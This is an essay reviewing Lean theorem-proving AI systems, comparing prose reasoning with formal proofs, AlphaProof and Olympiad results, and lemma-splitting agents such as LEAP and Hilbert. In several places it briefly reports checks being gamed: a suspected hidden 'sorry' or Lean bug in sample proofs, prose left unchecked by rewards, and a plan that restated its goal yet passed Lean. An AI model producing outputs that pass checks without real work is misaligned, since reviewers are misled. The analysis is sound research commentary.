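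Users in the Zulip Chat Archive noticed that, apart from the `apply?` step, neither sample proof seemed to establish anything nontrivial. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organization Epoch AI, raised the possibility of a hidden `sorry`. Jason Rute wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive that the set-size functions could trigger a bug in Lean. He expected the miniF2F score to change by only one problem but could not assess PutnamBench because the solutions were not yet public. The small model's 23 problems are therefore poor evidence that reasoning in prose can hurt performance, and the large model's 49 also need checking before anyone relies on them.

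### Prose or extra computation?

An attempt with a chain of thought uses about nine times as many tokens as one without for the large model, and ten times as many for the small one. Comparing equal numbers of attempts therefore gives the reasoning mode far more computation. Multiplying attempts by average length gives a rough comparison at equal cost:

| 671B model | Total tokens per problem | Problems proved |
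| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 attempts with chain of thought | 216,000 | 82.4% |
| 1,024 attempts without | 780,000 | 76.7% |
| 8,192 attempts without | 6.2 million | 78.3% |

The mode without reasoning still proved fewer problems than the mode with reasoning, even with about 29 times as many tokens. The small model shows the same pattern, though the difference is negligible. Its 8,192 attempts without reasoning used about 25 times as many tokens as its 32 attempts with reasoning, but proved 75.0 percent of the problems, compared with 75.6 percent.

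With a very small compute budget, several attempts without reasoning may work better than one with it. One attempt with reasoning takes the large model about as much compute as nine without. Ren and colleagues don't report a success rate for nine attempts, but each extra attempt adds less on average than the one before, so the rates for 1 and 32 attempts imply a rate of at least 63 percent for nine. A single attempt with reasoning proved 61.9 percent. The difference is within the margin of error, so reasoning has no clear advantage at this budget.

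The comparison still can't show how much of the gain is due to prose. When a model spends extra tokens on one long attempt instead of on more attempts, it can build on what it has already worked out, but a long rough draft in Lean might have let it do the same.

The two modes were also trained differently. Ren and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a further stage for the chain-of-thought mode, while the other mode learned from plain proofs that Lean had accepted. Some of the gap may come from the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 is a better control for this difference because both of its modes went through reinforcement learning, and its gap was about one point on miniF2F. But its outputs were too short to test long reasoning.

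The modes also don't separate prose from code cleanly. The chain of thought contains a formal sketch as well as prose, and the sketch could account for part of the benefit. In the other mode, the large model often added short comments to its code without being asked. Some of these are unlikely to help, such as "Use the polynomial equation to find the sum of cosines", which appears four times in its proof of an Olympiad problem about cosines.

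Two experiments would help show whether prose itself raises accuracy. One would give both modes the same reinforcement learning and the same generous length limit, and the other would train a model to plan at length in Lean alone. Ren and colleagues report neither. Their results don't justify crediting prose alone, but they make it likely that having room to work through a problem before committing to a proof raises accuracy considerably. Prose is an obvious way to use that room, because language models have learned from far more informal mathematics than Lean.

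### What the reward checks

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the reward depends on whether Lean accepts the final proof. When Lean accepts it, training reinforces the model's whole output, including the prose. The reward does not depend on whether the prose is true, whether a person could follow it, or whether the proof uses it.

Training does have some indirect effect on the prose. Reasoning that misleads the model produces fewer accepted proofs, so it should become rarer. But training does not penalize errors that don't harm the code or confusing explanations that the model can still use.

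Ren and colleagues print a long example that contains such errors. The problem, from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to show that if 1 < p < q < r and (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1, then (p, q, r) is (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15). The prose proof sets k equal to the quotient, shows that k must be 1, 2 or 3, and takes each case in turn. The plan is sensible, and a patient reader could follow most of it despite several false starts. For k = 3, the proof first rules out p = 2, then returns to that case and finds the solution (2, 4, 8).

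For k = 3 and p = 3, the prose gives the equation (3q − 6)(4r − 8) = −47, but the right side should be 20. The conclusion that this case has no solutions is still correct, because the left side is at least 72. The Lean proof doesn't contain this equation. It assumes p ≥ 3, lists some lower bounds and uses `nlinarith` to derive a contradiction.

The prose and the Lean proof also differ for k = 1. The prose rules this case out because it would require pq + pr + qr = p + q + r, and the left side is clearly larger. The Lean proof derives the same equation but reaches a contradiction less directly, by way of p = 2, q = 3 and r = 4. Both use the same overall division into cases, but several of the arguments within those cases differ.

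Ren and colleagues noticed during training that the proofs' structure often departed from the plan in the chain of thought. In the early training steps, they added a consistency reward that penalized proofs for leaving out any claim in the plan. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems, but give no figures for its effect.

This reward is a limited test of step match because it checks for the plan's formal claims in the finished code but doesn't compare the code with the prose. In the 1992 example, the formal sketch has four claims: p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3, r ≥ 4, and the theorem's conclusion. The sketch omits the division into k = 1, 2 and 3, which is central to the informal proof. A proof could include all four claims and reach the conclusion by any method.

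Xin and colleagues' rewards for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 had no term for consistency between the prose and the proof, and Lean-STaR's expert iteration kept every successful proof regardless of the thoughts generated with it. Later audits haven't necessarily checked the prose either. *ProofGate* is a set of checks for published AI proofs that its developers applied to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. It inspects axioms, looks for banned tactics, searches for counterexamples and scores how well formal statements match informal ones, but it doesn't compare the chain of thought with the proof.

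### Later provers, with and without prose

Goedel-Prover-V2 also combines a chain of thought with reinforcement learning. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) gives its success rate on the miniF2F test problems as 88.1 percent with 32 attempts, 5.7 points above DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Its developers added easier and harder variants of existing problems to the training data, and the model can try to correct its failed proofs. It has 32 billion parameters, about one-twentieth as many as DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

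Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, limited each training example to 8,192 tokens to save computation. If the prose reasoning and the Lean proof fitted together, the model learned from both. If they didn't, the researchers kept only the proof, and if the proof alone was too long, they discarded the example. The model therefore saw reasoning less often for the problems that needed the most of it, which are probably those where a reader would most want an explanation. Leang and colleagues report that this worked about as well as training on the full examples, and better than discarding every example that was too long.

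The researchers also used prose to check that each Lean statement matched the original informal problem. After one model translated the problem into Lean, another translated the Lean statement back into prose, and the researchers discarded the statement if the two informal versions disagreed. This process checked only the theorem's statement, not its proof. During reinforcement learning, a proof was rewarded only if it compiled and addressed the given formal statement, and the reward did not measure whether the reasoning was consistent with the code.

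Pythagoras-Prover with 4 billion parameters proved 86.1 percent of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts per problem, and the version with 32 billion reached 93.0 percent. Leang and colleagues altered the test problems, for example by generalizing or rewording them, and every prover they tested did worse. Some of the high scores may therefore reflect familiarity with the benchmark, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences between systems. This matters less when comparing two modes of one model, because both modes had similar exposure to the problems.

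Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, improved provers without prose guidance by giving the model feedback on individual tactics as well as on the whole proof. When a proof fails, Lean shows where the first error occurred. The tactics before that point receive one score, and the faulty tactic and everything after it receive another. If the tenth tactic fails, for example, the model can learn that the first nine were sound.

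The gains were modest. For a prover called STP-Lean, this training raised the success rate on the miniF2F test problems from 55.9 to 57.1 percent with 32 attempts and from 56.7 to 59.2 percent with 64. On ProofNet, the rate rose from 17.2 to 18.6 percent with 32 attempts but was essentially unchanged with 64. The method can't be applied to informal arguments, because Lean can't find the first wrong sentence in one. Even in Lean code, a sound tactic may contribute nothing to the proof, so the scores don't show which steps matter.

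For NanoProof, Kripner and Straka trained a small model from scratch, first on general mathematical text and then on Lean. It has no prose stage. Like the provers that came before Draft, Sketch, and Prove, it suggests one tactic at a time to a search program, and it also predicts how many steps remain. When a tactic splits the problem into parts, such as the two cases of an induction, the program can search each part separately. The system proved 50.8 percent of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts.

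That is far below the best provers with a chain of thought, but NanoProof also used far less computation and didn't start from a large pretrained model, so the gap can't be attributed to its lack of prose reasoning. Kripner and Straka also cite BFS-Prover-V2, which searches through tactics but starts from a pretrained language model. Its 32-billion-parameter version reached 86.1 percent, and 95.1 percent when the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the proofs.

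After finding a proof, NanoProof removes unnecessary tactics and checks that the rest still works. In one representative run, this shortened 59 percent of the proofs that had more than one tactic. Readers have fewer steps to follow, but they still have to work out why each one is there.

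## 2024 to 2025: Olympiad results from prose alone and from formal code alone

Most of the provers described so far wrote some prose before their Lean code, so it is hard to tell what prose or Lean can achieve alone. Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, give a rough answer. Contestants write informal proofs for six problems, each worth 7 points, in two sessions of 4.5 hours. In 2024, Google DeepMind tried the problems with AlphaProof, which wrote Lean without any informal argument. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI used systems that wrote only prose.

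### How AlphaProof works

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of AlphaProof, which NanoProof later followed on a much smaller scale. In both, a neural network suggests tactics to a search program and predicts how many steps remain. AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters.

Hubert and colleagues give the example of a tactic that defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. This is the key step in a standard proof that there is always a prime larger than n. If p were n or smaller, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, which is impossible. The tactic contains only the definition, so a reader has to know or work out the reason for it.

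The search program runs the suggested tactics in Lean, discards the invalid ones and adds the rest to a tree of partial proofs. From each state s, it follows the tactic a with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Q measures how close the proof seems to completion. It equals γ^(d − 1), where γ is a discount factor and d is the search's estimate of how many tactics are still needed, so a goal one tactic from the end gets the maximum of 1. π is the probability the network gives to the tactic. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and the sum is the total number of tries for all tactics at s. The second half of the formula therefore favours tactics with a high π but a low N(s, a). The values c(s) and τ control how widely the search explores.

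When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the program concentrates on the one that looks hardest. In training, the reward loses one point for each tactic, counted along the longest branch. Two parts that need 3 and 7 tactics therefore deduct 7 points, not 10, which encourages the network to divide goals evenly. The reward favours short proofs and does not take clarity into account.

AlphaProof's network learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 examples of a Lean goal and the tactic a person had used on it. To provide more theorems for practice, a version of Gemini, Google's language model, translated about 1 million prose problems into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from its successes. Mistranslated statements were still useful, because AlphaProof could try to settle them too.

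AlphaProof continues training while it works on the hardest problems. Gemini and a simpler program generate hundreds of thousands of variants of the Lean statement, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. The network trains on these variants until it proves the original statement or runs out of computing time.

These were its success rates on three benchmarks, where a TPU is one of Google's AI chips:

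| Computing per problem | miniF2F test, corrected | Past IMO problems, without geometry | PutnamBench, even-numbered years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, training on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, training on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues also recalculated the published result of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which reasons in prose first, for the same Putnam problems and found that it had proved 5.3 percent. AlphaProof proved about five times as many with two minutes of search and no prose. This suggests that a system with enough training can prove hard theorems in Lean without writing an informal proof first. The comparison is not controlled, however, because AlphaProof's training, including the translation of problems, took about 180,000 TPU-days.

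### The 2024 Olympiad

Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand, though on the first day even they could not translate one of the combinatorics problems. Google DeepMind chose this approach after consulting the judges, who cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems, not translate them. In a side experiment, Google DeepMind's automatic translator succeeded on problems 1, 2 and 6. Before the contest, it had produced a correct statement on its first attempt for 60 percent of 50 sample IMO problems. Google DeepMind used a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, for the geometry problem because Lean's library lacked concepts such as incircles.

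Several problems required an answer as well as a proof. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers to each, and AlphaProof tried to eliminate the wrong ones. It disproved 99 percent of them for problem 1 and 98 percent for problem 2, but only 7 percent for problem 6.

AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of computing on each. Only five contestants solved problem 6. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

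Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, gave all four solutions full marks. The total was 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof earned 21 points and AlphaGeometry 2 earned 7.

### The 2025 Olympiad

A year later, prose-only systems reached the gold-medal threshold of 35 points within the contest's time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that a version of Gemini that explores several solutions in parallel scored 35. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports the same score for an experimental OpenAI model.

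Two systems that produce Lean proofs also did well. *Seed-Prover* (ByteDance, 2025) describes one, and *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a gold-medal score for the other, Aristotle.

| System | Form of the proofs | Result | Time | Who or what checked them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's experimental model | Prose | 5 of 6 problems, 35 points | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Three former IMO medallists |
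| Gemini Deep Think | Prose | 5 of 6 problems, 35 points | Within the 4.5-hour limit | IMO coordinators |
| Seed-Prover | Lean, with a separate geometry engine | 5 of 6 problems | 2 seconds for geometry, days for two others | Lean and the geometry engine |
| Aristotle | Lean | Gold-medal score | – | Lean |

The table shows that prose-only systems could solve about as many problems as systems that used Lean, in much less time. The table is a poor test of Lean without prose, because Seed-Prover and Aristotle both reason in prose before writing code. AlphaProof is a better example of a system with only a formal layer.

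The two prose-only results also rest on different evidence. According to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that OpenAI hadn't used the IMO's official marking guidelines. OpenAI did publish its proofs, so other mathematicians could check them. The IMO confirmed that Gemini's answers were complete and correct, but its review did not cover how the system had produced them.

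The coordinators also found Gemini's solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow, according to Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president. His comment appears in Google DeepMind's own announcement, but the coordinators did have to read the proofs closely. By contrast, experts had to translate the 2024 systems' formal proofs back into prose.

### Reasons for choosing one layer

Hubert and colleagues argue that formal proof helps with learning as well as correctness. Lean can check every attempt, so a system can learn by trial and error even when nobody has a solution to compare with. In prose, researchers have to compare the model's reasoning with a known proof or rely on a checker that may be wrong. ByteDance likewise argues in *Seed-Prover* that reinforcement learning needs a reliable reward, and that it is extremely difficult to verify informal proofs well enough to provide one.

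The case for prose is that it avoids translation into formal code and applies to much more than mathematics. Luong and Lockhart stress that Gemini worked directly from the official problem text. In an announcement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, OpenAI's Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and longer thinking time rather than methods designed for one task. His colleague Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that most real work has no single answer to check. A model that learns to write good proofs without a mechanical checker may therefore learn something useful elsewhere. Wei also saw it as progress that the model gave no answer to problem 6, since earlier models often invented one.

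Whether the argument for prose or for formal code is stronger depends largely on who will check the proofs. The IMO has experienced graders and only six problems, so prose works well there. Prose works much less well for the millions of attempts a model makes during training, or for a proof so long that few experts would read it. Luong and Lockhart expect future systems to combine natural language with formal verification.

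### Measuring the gap

The Olympiad systems differed too much in computing time and training for their results to measure the gap between prose and Lean. Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2026) write in *Hilbert* that specialized Lean provers solved substantially fewer problems than general-purpose models did in prose. Their own system, which uses both kinds of model, proved 70.0 percent of PutnamBench. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a "massive gap" in capability and efficiency. Its developers ask whether formal proving is still worth its "heavy performance tax", and claim to have narrowed the gap on undergraduate and graduate problems.

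Kung and colleagues give more specific figures, for 60 Olympiad-style problems that they call Lean-IMO-Bench. Half are in a Basic set and half in an Advanced set:

| Task | Model | Basic | Advanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informal proof, one attempt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Lean proof, average attempt | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Lean proof, 128 attempts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 3.3% |
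| Lean proof from a correct informal proof, average attempt | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Lean proof from a correct informal proof, 128 attempts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 3.3% |

The newer model did much worse in Lean, even with 128 attempts, than the older one did in prose, but the scores probably don't measure the same thing. Each set has 30 problems, so 55.2 and 17.6 percent don't correspond to whole numbers of problems, but they do match 116 and 37 points out of 210, the total if each problem is worth 7 points. The human graders therefore seem to have given partial credit, whereas Lean accepts only complete proofs.

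*MA-ProofBench* (2026) poses problems in mathematical analysis at two levels of difficulty and counts only fully correct proofs. With one attempt per problem, GLM-5.1, a general-purpose model, wrote 90 correct informal proofs at the first level and 75 at the second. In Lean, its success rate was close to zero even with 32 attempts. Another language model, GPT-5.5, judged the informal proofs and may have missed errors in some of them.

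### Why models do worse in Lean

Lenient grading probably exaggerates the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it. For the two rates to match, GPT-5.5 would have had to be wrong about nearly all of GLM-5.1's accepted proofs. The IMO coordinators marked Gemini's solutions by the same criteria as the students' and still gave it 35 points.

A shortage of Lean data is a bigger cause. AlphaProof's 300,000 human examples contained about 5 million tokens of tactics, one for every 60,000 tokens of the general text it had learned from. Data that pairs prose with Lean is even scarcer. *ProofBridge* (2025) reports that most such collections contain only statements, and that those with proofs are much smaller. AlphaProof made up for the shortage by generating its own proofs, which took an amount of computing power that few research groups have.

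Another cause is the library, which sometimes lacks a needed result or definition, as it did for Olympiad geometry in 2024. But Lean-IMO-Bench needs only elementary mathematics, and just 14 of its 60 problems are in geometry, so missing results probably explain little of the gap there. A model may also fail to find or correctly use something the library does contain. *TheoremBench* (2026) lists obstacles such as strict rules about names and types and a library that keeps changing. In *MA-ProofBench*, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking wrote worse informal proofs than GLM-5.1 but was the best of the open general-purpose models in Lean. The researchers attribute this partly to its familiarity with the library.

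Even a model that uses the library correctly has to write out much more detail than a mathematician would. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) points out that the steps of an informal proof often don't correspond to tactics. Seed-Prover's proofs of Olympiad problems could exceed 1,000 lines, and one error makes Lean reject the whole proof. Models can also lose track of their progress. Some failed proofs in *MathAdv* (2026) repeated the same command many times without changing what remained to be proved.

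Kung and colleagues conclude that writing valid Lean is the main difficulty, not mathematical reasoning. Their best evidence is that giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct informal proof did not change the share of problems it solved in 128 attempts. The proof should have helped if the model had lacked only the idea. Their conclusion is less convincing for the Advanced set as a whole, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's informal proofs earned only 17.6 percent because many of the problems were too hard for that model even in prose.

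### The gap in 2026

At the 2026 Olympiad, two Chinese companies claimed the first perfect scores by AI systems. Huawei said its system Celia earned all 42 points, and Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, said the same of dots-note-3.0. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants earned a perfect score, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Chen (2026) adds in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0 is the lightest of three related models.

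Xiaohongshu says it received the problems after the students had finished, allowed no human intervention and sent its solutions to the IMO organizers for grading. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian newspaper report, also describes both results as officially graded. The investor Deedy Das reported perfect scores for four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul notes that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked those solutions. This makes Das's results much weaker evidence, since a lenient marker could give the same scores to flawed solutions.

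In Lean, a model's success depends on whether it has to produce the whole proof at once. Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, with 128 attempts at each, and it proved none. The same model proved all 12 when they used it in LEAP, a system that lets it plan, divide the problem into lemmas and correct its code using Lean's error messages. On Lean-IMO-Bench, LEAP raised the model's success rate from under 10 percent to 70 percent.

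These tests, published in June 2026, suggest that general-purpose models could not yet write Lean directly as well as they wrote prose. Companies have released stronger models since, so the gap may have narrowed. On contest problems, though, LEAP, a system built around such a model, had already overcome much of the difficulty without further training in Lean. LEAP drafts an informal argument before each formal attempt, so its results are not evidence for using Lean alone.

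## 2025 to 2026: agents that plan in prose and prove lemma by lemma

LEAP is one of several recent systems that return to the three stages of Draft, Sketch, and Prove with much stronger models. A general-purpose language model plans the proof in prose and turns the plan into a formal sketch, and the system then tries to prove each subgoal separately. If it can't prove a subgoal, it treats the subgoal as a new theorem, writes a plan for it, splits it and tries again, whereas the original 2022 system failed if even one subgoal remained unproved. The newer systems split repeatedly while solving a problem, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used a single round of splitting to produce training examples.

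Developers call these systems agents because the language model takes many actions on one problem, such as running Lean and reading the error messages, instead of answering once.

### The loop

The details differ, but most of these systems follow roughly this procedure:

```
prove(goal, depth):
    try to prove the goal directly
    if Lean accepts a proof: return it
    if depth has reached the limit: give up

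    repeat a fixed number of times:
        write an informal proof of the goal
        turn it into a formal sketch:
            a main proof, plus lemmas marked "sorry"
        if Lean rejects the sketch: repair it or start again
        if a lemma looks false, or no easier than the goal:
            revise the sketch
        for each lemma: prove(lemma, depth + 1)
        if every lemma now has a proof:
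            return the completed sketch
    give up
```

Once Lean accepts a sketch, the system can work on each lemma separately. Lean's check doesn't establish whether the lemmas are true or whether they are easier to prove than the theorem, so another part of the system has to assess both.

### A theorem that needs a second split

Kung and colleagues print some of LEAP's plans for a problem about polynomials. The theorem is that for any infinite sequence of integers c₀, c₁, c₂, … with c₀ nonzero, there is some k for which the polynomial c₀ + c₁x + … + cₖxᵏ has fewer than k distinct real roots.

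LEAP's sketch sets K = c₁² − 2c₀c₂ and chooses k to be the larger of 2 and K + 1. If the list begins 2, −3, 1, for example, then K is 5 and k is 6. The sketch relies on four lemmas:

- `root_count_bound_implies_eq`: if the polynomial does not have fewer than k real roots, then it has exactly k, and its degree is k.
- `k_le_K_of_eq`: if k is at least 2 and the polynomial has degree k and exactly k real roots, then k ≤ K.
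- `k_target_ge_two`: the chosen k is at least 2.
- `k_target_gt_K`: the chosen k is greater than K.

The main proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the theorem fails for the chosen k. By the first lemma, the polynomial has k real roots and degree k. The second lemma then gives k ≤ K, which contradicts the fourth. Lean can accept this argument while all four lemmas are still unproved.

Three of the lemmas are fairly routine. The second contains the main idea of the proof, and LEAP split it again. The prose plan for that split starts by multiplying cₖ, for each root, by all the *other* roots, which gives k numbers z₁, …, zₖ. Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots, show that the squares of these numbers add up to K and that the product of the numbers is a nonzero integer. The product of the squares is therefore at least 1. By the inequality between arithmetic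 and geometric means, the sum of the squares is then at least k, so K ≥ k.

The polynomial x² − 3x + 2 is a simple test case. Its roots are 1 and 2, so the two numbers are 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 5. This sum equals K and is at least 2, as the lemma requires.

The plan proposes seven smaller lemmas for proving `k_le_K_of_eq`. One extracts the coefficients, one counts the roots, four are algebraic identities and the last is the inequality. Proofs of these seven complete `k_le_K_of_eq`, which together with the other three lemmas proves the theorem.

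### Who plans and who proves

Hilbert, which Varambally and colleagues built at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, gives planning and proving to different models. It has four components:

- The reasoner is a general-purpose model, usually Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes the prose and the sketches.
- The prover is a smaller model trained to write Lean, either DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 7 billion parameters or Goedel-Prover-V2 with 32 billion.
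- The verifier runs Lean.
- The retriever searches mathlib for theorems whose descriptions resemble a query.

The prover makes four attempts at the theorem. If they all fail, the reasoner looks up relevant theorems, writes a detailed informal proof and translates it into a sketch. It then states each gap in the sketch as a separate theorem, or subgoal. The prover makes the first four attempts at each subgoal because it costs much less to run than the reasoner. If those fail, the reasoner assesses whether the subgoal is true and, if so, tries to write a short proof. It abandons a faulty attempt that exceeds 30 lines, since a long proof suggests that the subgoal needs splitting. Hilbert then applies the whole procedure to that subgoal, to a maximum depth of five.

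ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 also divides the work, but its developers trained a separate model for each job. One writes informal proofs, one turns them into sketches and one proves lemmas in Lean. According to *Seed-Prover 1.5*, the Lean prover can search mathlib and run Python, and it stores each lemma that Lean accepts so that it doesn't have to write it again. During training, its attempts shortened from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000 while its success rate rose.

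LEAP has no specialized prover, so Gemini 3.1 Pro writes both the prose and the Lean. Kung and colleagues found that general-purpose models make better use of error messages than specialized provers do. On the easier half of Lean-IMO-Bench, replacing 128 separate attempts with one attempt and up to 20 corrections raised the share of problems Gemini 3.1 Pro proved from 20.0 to 36.6 percent, but lowered Goedel-Prover-V2's share from 10.0 to 6.6 percent.

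*MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) also uses models without extra training. Separate agents handle planning, checking and writing Lean, in a loop that revises the plan itself when a proof fails.

Three other systems use parts of the same design. Aristotle combines informal reasoning by a general model with specialized components for Lean. Prover Agent has a small reasoning model propose steps and lemmas in prose, translates them into Lean, and passes them to a prover. DSP+ updates Draft, Sketch, and Prove by using modern provers to fill the gaps. Varambally and colleagues criticize DSP+ for splitting the problem only once, which leaves it unable to handle a subgoal that is still too hard.

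### Keeping bad plans out

In LEAP's sketches, the main proof must be complete and `sorry` may appear only in the newly proposed lemmas, so any gaps can only be there.

LEAP stores its goals and sketches in a graph. A goal may have several sketches, and proving all the lemmas in any one of them proves the goal. Sketches that use the same lemma share it, so LEAP has to prove it only once. LEAP rejects any sketch that would make the graph circular, since two lemmas could then depend on each other.

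A plan can satisfy all these rules without making progress. In one of LEAP's attempts at a Putnam problem, the goal was to show that two sets had the same size. The model unfolded the definitions to get an intermediate lemma, then folded them back to get a "new" lemma identical to the original goal. The plan was still valid in Lean. LEAP normally has a language model review each plan and reject lemmas that don't simplify the problem, but Kung and colleagues had switched the reviewer off for this experiment. LEAP failed on the problem in eight runs without the reviewer but succeeded within two runs with it, though this comparison covers only a single problem.

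False lemmas are the other danger, and some are false only because of Lean's conventions. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so Lean defines 1/0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0. A lemma that is correct in a textbook may be false in Lean if its statement doesn't exclude such cases. The instructions for both Hilbert and Seed-Prover 1.5 include a warning about this.

ByteDance built sketch checking into the training of Seed-Prover 1.5. The sketch model receives a reward of 1 if its sketch contains at least three lemmas, Lean accepts the structure, and the quality score is at least 0.7. Otherwise it receives −1. A model that reasons in prose starts by looking for false lemmas and rejects the sketch if it finds one. Another model then compares the sketch with the informal proof.

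The judging model's instructions require it to veto a sketch whose strategy contradicts the informal proof, for instance one that uses induction on n when the prose splits into cases on x. It must also veto a main proof that relies entirely on one lemma with the same goal as the theorem. For the remaining sketches, 40 percent of the score depends on how well the lemmas match an ideal plan, which the judge derives from the informal proof, and 60 percent on how useful they are. The total is multiplied by the share of the lemmas that the main proof uses.

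This reward is a better test of step match than the one Ren and colleagues used for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which only checked whether the plan's formal claims appeared in the finished code. But a language model judges the match, and a sketch can get a decent score with only moderate agreement. The reward also applies only to the sketch. The model that fills the gaps earns 1 for any proof that Lean accepts, whether or not it follows the informal proof at that step.

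### Results and computing budgets

The systems' results on PutnamBench are hard to compare because their developers measured computing in different ways. In this table, an H20-day is one day of work by an Nvidia H20 chip:

| System | Problems proved | Computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DSP+ | 23 of 644 | 128 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone | 86 of 644 | 184 attempts, with self-correction |
| Hilbert with gpt-oss-120b as reasoner | 88 of 660 | – |
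| Seed-Prover | 331 of 657 | 18 H20-days per problem |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, Lean prover alone | 359 of 660 | 8 attempts of up to 8 rounds |
| Hilbert with Gemini 2.5 Pro as reasoner | 462 of 660 | Repeated retries, total not recorded |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, whole system | 580 of 660 | 10 H20-days per problem |

Seed-Prover, the earlier ByteDance system, also solved more problems with more compute. *Seed-Prover* reports solving 201 problems in its light setting, and 331 in total after the developers ran a setting that used more compute on the rest.

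Varambally and colleagues later reran Hilbert with a single attempt per problem to measure how much computation it used. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it used an average of 24.4 million tokens per solved problem. The median number of calls to a language model was 817 and the mean was 5,352, so a few problems account for much of the total.

LEAP, Numina-Lean-Agent (a general coding agent for Lean) and a system from the company Axiom each proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. LEAP took 822 minutes in total and about 28 million tokens. Kung and colleagues give times of 2,682 minutes for Axiom's system and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent. Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 11 problems within nine hours, using up to 40 H20-days per problem. Li and colleagues report that MerLean-Prover proved all 12 in much less time than the next-best system that did. The developers made these measurements themselves,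 on different models and hardware, so the figures don't establish which design is most efficient.

On Lean-IMO-Bench, Kung and colleagues ran the competing systems themselves, with two runs per problem:

| System | Basic set | Advanced set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hilbert | 36.6% | 6.6% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Aristotle | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.7% | 43.3% |
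| LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% |

LEAP's failures were mostly in geometry and in the harder combinatorics problems. It proved all the algebra and number theory problems in both sets.

### Which benchmarks still distinguish between systems?

These are the highest scores that the developers of these systems reported:

| Benchmark | Highest score | System and date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| miniF2F test problems | 99.6% | Seed-Prover, July 2025 |
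| PutnamBench | 87.9% | Seed-Prover 1.5, December 2025 |
| Putnam 2025 | 12 of 12 | Four systems, by June 2026 |
| FATE-H, graduate algebra | 80% | Seed-Prover 1.5, December 2025 |
| FATE-X, algebra at the level of PhD exams or beyond | 33% | Seed-Prover 1.5, December 2025 |
| CombiBench | 48% | Seed-Prover 1.5, December 2025 |
| FormalQualBench, theorems from PhD qualifying exams | 10 of 23 | MerLean-Prover, May 2026 |
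| Lean-IMO-Bench, Advanced set | 56.7% | LEAP, June 2026 |

Kung and colleagues call miniF2F and PutnamBench saturated, meaning that the best systems' scores are too high to show which system is better. This is clearly true of miniF2F, where Hilbert missed only two of the 244 test problems. PutnamBench still had 80 unsolved problems in December 2025, but little room remains for large improvements. Apart from Putnam 2025, the other benchmarks in the table had more room for improvement when these tests took place. Stronger models have appeared since, so some of these scores are probably out of date.

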